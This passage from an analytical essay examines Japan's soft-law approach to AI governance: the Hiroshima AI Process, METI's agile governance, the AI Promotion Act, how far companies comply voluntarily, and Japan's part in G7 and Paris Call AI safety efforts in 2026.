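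In May 2024, Japan launched a Friends Group for countries that support the spirit of the process. By August 2026 it had 70 members, including the EU, up from 58 in October 2025. A separate community of companies and other organisations that support the group's work had 52 members in October 2026. These are signs of diplomatic success, but as Akinai points out, a larger Friends Group does not by itself lead to more reports.

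In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, written for the World Economic Forum, Callegari and Alaamer see the process as a way to connect countries with different laws. They argue that it lets companies show they are accountable where there is no binding regulation, and gives countries still building AI institutions something to align with. The second benefit seems more secure, because a government can adopt the principles without trusting any company's report, whereas accountability depends on whether the reports are true.

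### Was the code voluntary because of METI?

The Hiroshima AI Process resembles agile governance in several ways. Its code sets aims and leaves most of the methods to companies, as METI's goal-based regulation would. Publishing a report is similar to METI's "comply and explain". The G7 also intended the principles and code to be living documents, and it has revised the questionnaire once. That revision changed how companies report, so it is closer to the inner loop of METI's cycle than to the outer one, in which the goals themselves are reviewed.

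These similarities are weaker evidence of influence because they have other plausible explanations. Takaichi's principles were already voluntary and general in 2016. In its 2019 principles, the OECD had already advised governments to review and adapt their rules for AI. And the G7 had little choice in 2023. Of its two largest members, the EU was negotiating a detailed law, while the United States had no general AI law and was collecting voluntary commitments from its leading developers. In May 2023, the month Kishida launched the process, American and EU officials said they would draft their own voluntary code of conduct for AI. A G7 code that both could accept was therefore very likely to be voluntary, regardless of what METI had written.

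Yoshinaga gives a broader version of this explanation, arguing that binding global rules are unlikely because countries differ in legal traditions, institutions and technology. In this account, Japan instead works for gradual convergence through shared principles. Yoshinaga also connects the Hiroshima process with *wa*, the Japanese value of harmony. Culture may have affected how Japan ran the talks, but it explains little of the outcome, since Washington and Brussels were planning a voluntary code of their own.

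A fairer test of influence is whether the Hiroshima process adopted the parts of METI's model that nobody else was likely to suggest. METI wanted governments to monitor international agreements and work together to enforce them. It also wanted heavy penalties, strict liability and leniency for companies that cooperate. The Hiroshima process has none of these. If it had been based on METI's reports, at least one should have appeared in it, even if only as a subject for later work.

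MIC's role supports the same conclusion. It proposed the 2016 principles, it runs the Hiroshima process's official website, and its minister spoke for the process at the G7 in October 2026. METI was also involved, as a joint host at Takasaki and as co-author with MIC of the AI Guidelines for Business. Those guidelines, first issued four months after the G7 completed the Hiroshima framework, combine METI's agile approach with the principles Japan had promoted abroad. The two ministries' ideas therefore came together mainly in Japan's domestic guidance.

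METI's reports on agile governance probably gave Japanese officials a vocabulary and a better argument for a policy Japan already had. Arguing that technology changes too fast for fixed rules is more persuasive than arguing that the United States will not sign a treaty. The public texts do not show that the reports had any greater influence, though negotiators' drafts or memoirs could.

Japan's preference for non-binding rules also has limits. In February 2025 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a treaty that binds the countries that ratify it. The treaty may have been easier for Japan to accept because it leaves each government considerable freedom in how it deals with private companies.

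### The G7 and the Paris Call in 2026

By 2026 the discussion had moved towards the most capable models. On 20 October the G7's digital ministers met online under a French chair, who issued a statement on risks from "frontier" AI, including cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of control. The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage, including before release. The chair also called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and raised the option of a high-level group to link the G7's separate work on technology, cybersecurity, finance and diplomacy, but the ministers did not decide to create one.

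The statement still relies on voluntary cooperation with developers and lists the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work that the G7 could use. MIC's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, said it was important for the Hiroshima process to respond nimbly to new risks. His remark is consistent with agile governance, but it doesn't show that METI's reports influenced him. Akinai suggests a more practical motive. When the G7 builds on existing work, Japan can bring a framework it already runs, whereas a new institution would start a contest over who designs and leads it.

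Takaichi joined another French-hosted meeting online on 9 November, this time as prime minister. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that she warned about cyberattacks and loss of control, called for international cooperation, and said Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. She had already included controllability in her 2016 list.

The meeting produced the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI safety, but reports conflict on whether Japan signed it. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit*, on the German-language news site Sumikai, that Takaichi did not. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, lists six countries, not including Japan, but says the Call was still open to new signatories. Government.nl's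 *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone to the list.

The Dutch list is the best evidence on whether Japan signed, because it comes from a government that signed and is more recent than Canada's. It is not conclusive, because Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, so one of the governments may have made a mistake. Jiji Press did not report whether Japan signed. Japan most likely did, in which case there is no refusal to explain. Even if it did not, a preference for soft law would be a poor explanation, since the Call carries no legal penalties.

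The Call goes further than the Hiroshima code in some respects, although it names the Hiroshima process as part of its groundwork. Signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. If Japan signed, it accepted that public authorities should oversee the most advanced developers. That same month, its government outlined a bill to punish companies that disobey safety orders.

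## What do commentators say about relying on voluntary rules?

Supporters of Japan's approach argue that companies there follow official guidance even when they could legally ignore it. If so, penalties would add paperwork but little safety. The evidence that companies follow the guidance is thin, and it is weakest for the foreign companies that build most of the leading AI models.

### Do companies comply without penalties?

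Yoshinaga, who studies AI law and policy at Keio University, gives several reasons why companies might follow voluntary rules. A company that ignores a guideline could damage its reputation, lose government support or provoke a stricter law. Yoshinaga thinks companies fear reputational damage far more than legal penalties. Leading companies also often sit on the commissions that write the guidelines, which makes it awkward to ignore them.

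The telecoms company NTT, for example, says in the University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) that it joined the OECD-led task force that designed the Hiroshima reporting framework. It thinks companies should work together to manage AI risk. A company that helped write the framework's questions will probably answer them, but it also had a chance to keep out any it would rather not answer.

Public contracts put some pressure on companies to follow voluntary rules. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline that applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to government purchases of generative AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no hard law among the five Japanese instruments it covers, but classes the provisions of Japan's 2026 procurement guideline as requirements or enforcement. A Japanese interviewee in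 the study said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and that compliance comes through bidding and procurement. This is one person's account, and companies that don't sell to the government would not face this pressure.

Yoshinaga says many technology companies were already following the three guidelines that the AI Guidelines for Business replaced, but gives no figures. The other evidence is mixed. Some companies admitted that their compliance with the Corporate Governance Code was a formality, which suggests that concern for reputation can produce compliance on paper. The number of Japanese organisations reporting under the Hiroshima framework has not grown since the framework began, and some companies, possibly foreign ones, refused to cooperate with an investigation under the AI Promotion Act.

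Yoshinaga argues that foreign companies also have reason to comply because they could face restrictions on their operations or tighter oversight. But the AI Promotion Act gives the government no power to impose such restrictions, and a developer in California can sell a chatbot to Japanese users over the internet. That developer may care about its reputation in Japan, but probably less than a Japanese company such as NTT does.

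Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that some members of the working group reviewing the Act wanted new rules to be enforceable abroad. Others pointed out that sector laws mostly govern how people use AI and do not cover how models are developed and tested. They also discussed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developers of these models may be unknown, in which case fear for their reputation will not restrain them.

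Yoshinaga accepts that the model depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger measures if voluntary rules fail to ensure responsible development. According to Jiji Press, a government panel proposed a similar test in December 2024, saying that regulation should cover only matters that companies could not be expected to address voluntarily. The November 2026 bill suggests the government now thinks the most dangerous systems meet that test.

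The bill does not prove that voluntary rules failed. On Yoshinaga's account, companies comply with them partly because they fear stricter laws, and that fear will fade if the government never passes any. The working group also had other reasons to act, including the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and the duties that the EU and California already impose on developers.

### Whose views has the government heard?

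Some companies asked for more law than you would expect from Yoshinaga's account. Anthropic's Japanese arm proposed binding duties to report serious incidents and to publish or file a risk report every six months. Google wanted any reporting duty to cover mainly incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan, and to fit with existing reports on cyber incidents.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun pointed out that the working group's outline overlaps with many of the companies' proposals. It would protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and bring Japan's rules into line with those abroad. These aims are sensible and the companies know the technology well, so the overlap does not show that the companies captured the process. But the Cabinet Office has not published the submissions from OpenAI's Japanese arm or the Tokyo company Sakana AI, so outsiders cannot fully compare what companies asked for with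 what they got.

The government has consulted more widely before. Its draft report on AI law received 4,557 comments in four weeks from December 2024 to January 2025, according to the panel's secretariat. Of these, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217, and 38 organisations sent the other 340. The organisations included an electronics industry association, newspaper publishers, music rights holders and an association of consumer advisers. The panel kept its preference for voluntary efforts in the final report. Industry comments had also influenced METI's expert group in 2021.

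### Has the approach increased the use of AI?

Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo argue that Japan's government worried less about the risks of AI than about the consequences of leaving it unused. Their review appeared in the journal *Risk Sciences*, and its publisher summarises it in KeAi Publishing's *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (2026). Japan lacks workers in nursing, farming, construction, retail and logistics, and many of the engineers who maintain its companies' ageing computer systems will soon retire.

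By this standard, the results are mixed. Since parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply, and the share of companies trying it has approached international levels. But smaller companies are as far behind large ones in deploying AI as before, and Japanese companies still rate their own digital transformation near the bottom of the scale.

Wang argues that promotion makes AI cheaper to try but does not provide the money, technical staff or managerial authority that a company needs to reorganise its work. For example, the staff of a small parts maker can start using a chatbot right away, but before the company can use AI to plan production, it may have to replace an old ordering system and hire someone who understands the new one. Neither a voluntary guideline nor a strict law would help much with these changes.

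It is also hard to credit the Act with the rise in use. AI models improved and spread around the world in the same period, so Japanese people would probably have used them more anyway. A better test would compare Japan with a similar country that had no such law.

Wang and Yokoyama's surveys suggest another obstacle to AI adoption. Japanese respondents scored among the highest of the countries surveyed on AI knowledge tests but were the least confident in their own understanding. They were more reluctant to trust AI than to accept it. If distrust is holding people back, rules that make AI safer might increase its use, and Japan would not have to choose between regulation and adoption. But the surveys do not show that binding rules would create more trust than guidelines do.

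Removing old rules has not been enough either. Habuka reports in *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* (2025), written for CSIS, that by the end of May 2025 the government had revised 7,983 of the 8,162 laws, regulations and official circulars it had targeted, about 98%. Many had required a person to inspect something by eye or to be present on site.

A company may therefore be allowed to replace an inspector with AI, but the revised rules do not specify how good the AI must be or make clear who is liable if it malfunctions and, for example, misses a crack in a bridge. Habuka thinks companies will struggle to rely on AI for such work until both points are clear. METI's model would have avoided at least part of this problem, because a statutory goal would set the level of safety the company had to reach.

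The panel that began work in November 2026 is now considering the liability question. George Shishido, who also leads the review of the AI Promotion Act, chairs the panel, which aims to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). Clearer law might encourage companies to use AI more, since it is currently unclear whether the user, the service provider or the developer has to pay for an AI agent's mistake.

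### Rare disasters and a law that promotes AI

Wang and Yokoyama also warn that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare but very harmful events. A hotel with dirty rooms soon loses guests, but a developer with poor safeguards against biological weapons could operate for years without any visible failure. During that time it would have as good a reputation as a careful competitor and would have spent less. METI accepted a version of this argument when it allowed for detailed law on nuclear power.

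They also warn that a law written to promote AI may become hard to turn into one that restrains it, because ministries and companies organise themselves around the original aim and may resist a different one. But KeAi Publishing also reports a counterargument from the review that the government revises its Basic Plan every year and can change course without amending the law. The annual revisions continued after a change of prime minister, and the second plan newly emphasises changing how organisations work and make decisions.

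The government can change its spending, targets and guidance by revising the plan, but only parliament can give it the power to order a company to fix an unsafe model. The counterargument is therefore persuasive about small companies' slow adoption of AI but much less persuasive about disasters.

The November bill is better evidence that Japan can change course, since the government outlined it less than fifteen months after the Act came fully into force. The Act requires the government to review how the law is working and take any necessary measures. But the original aim of promoting AI still strongly influences policy. In its outline, the working group called it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the basic policy. Members had raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct penalties where public safety was at stake, but the group rejected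 direct penalties.

### Japan as a "trusted nexus"

Habuka argues that Japan could become a "trusted nexus" between countries with different AI rules. Like the United States, Japan prefers to regulate AI sector by sector, but its AI Guidelines for Business recommend much the same processes as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A Japanese company that follows the guidelines has already done some of the work it needs to sell in Europe.

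Habuka also thinks Japan asks less of other countries than the United States does. In its July 2025 AI plan, the Trump administration sought to remove references to diversity and climate change from a federal risk framework, and to promote American standards along with exports of American AI. Japan wants different rules to work together and accepts that countries have different values.

Habuka helped create agile governance, so this is partly a self-assessment. Countries that already agree on a lot are also easier to connect. The Hiroshima texts came from seven democracies and the EU, and they affirm democracy and human rights. Masaaki Taira, a former Japanese digital minister, has warned that openness cannot balance innovation and safety without global rules that include China, according to the Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026). Taira's objection is serious because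 China is a leading developer of AI and does not belong to the G7.

Critics could also object that Japan's policy is really industrial policy, and its supporters would mostly agree. Habuka calls it "industrial policy-focused", and Shigeru Ishiba, prime minister when the Act passed, wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop AI. This gives Japan a reason to prefer international rules that require little of companies, though it does not make Japan dishonest as a go-between.

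Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, make a more practical case. They compare AI rules in the G7 countries with the Hiroshima code and find that the two are highly compatible. They also concede that soft law offers no guarantee that anyone will follow it. Their proposals for strengthening the code include:

- a common vocabulary, so that a "serious incident", for example, means the same thing in Tokyo and Paris
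- stronger frameworks for managing risk, and common standards that cover a system from design to retirement
- better ways for the people affected by AI to take part
- specific means of redress for people whom AI harms
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI.

Redress would probably change the most. The code sets out how developers should behave but gives people they harm no way to obtain compensation. A common vocabulary would be much easier to agree on and would make companies' reports easier to compare.

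Similar wording is also a weak form of interoperability, because a company saves much more work if one country accepts what it has already done for another. Anthropic's Japanese arm has asked Japan to count a company's Hiroshima report towards any reports required by the AI Promotion Act, and Habuka has suggested using the Hiroshima reports in investigations under the Act. Nobody checks these voluntary reports now. Either step would give them some legal weight, and officials would then have a stronger reason to check them.

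### How Japanese is the approach?

Several commentators attribute Japan's approach partly to its culture. Habuka suggests that the EU is stricter about AI that evaluates people, such as hiring software, because Europeans see AI strictly as a tool, while Japanese people are more comfortable with AI as something closer to an equal.

Wang and Yokoyama's finding that few Japanese people trust AI makes Habuka's argument less convincing. It does not quite refute the argument, since someone may be happy to work beside a robot without wanting it to judge their job application. But hiring software does judge job applications, and Japan's light approach also covers many systems that do not evaluate people.

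Yoshinaga points to a different tradition, in which Japan learns from other countries and adapts what it finds. The AI Guidelines for Business draw on American, British and EU documents, among others. Christian Oberlaender similarly reads METI's agile governance reports as a selective use of global ideas. This fits the reports well, since METI's own contribution was to combine ideas it had borrowed. It took the word "agile", the "comply or explain" principle from British corporate governance, and deferred prosecution agreements from the United States.

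Foreign politics also explains some changes that were too quick to be cultural. The government's 2025 bill left out the duties that a ruling-party team had proposed a year earlier. By then, as Ichikawa points out, the second Trump administration and the Paris AI summit were moving the international debate towards innovation.

Organisations outside Japan also obey non-binding guidance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes similar cases in Chile and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati central bank's 2026 guidance on AI is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. Any country whose regulators control something companies need could get them to follow guidelines in this way. Japan's government has this leverage over companies that want public contracts, but much less over a foreign AI developer that needs neither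 a contract nor a licence.
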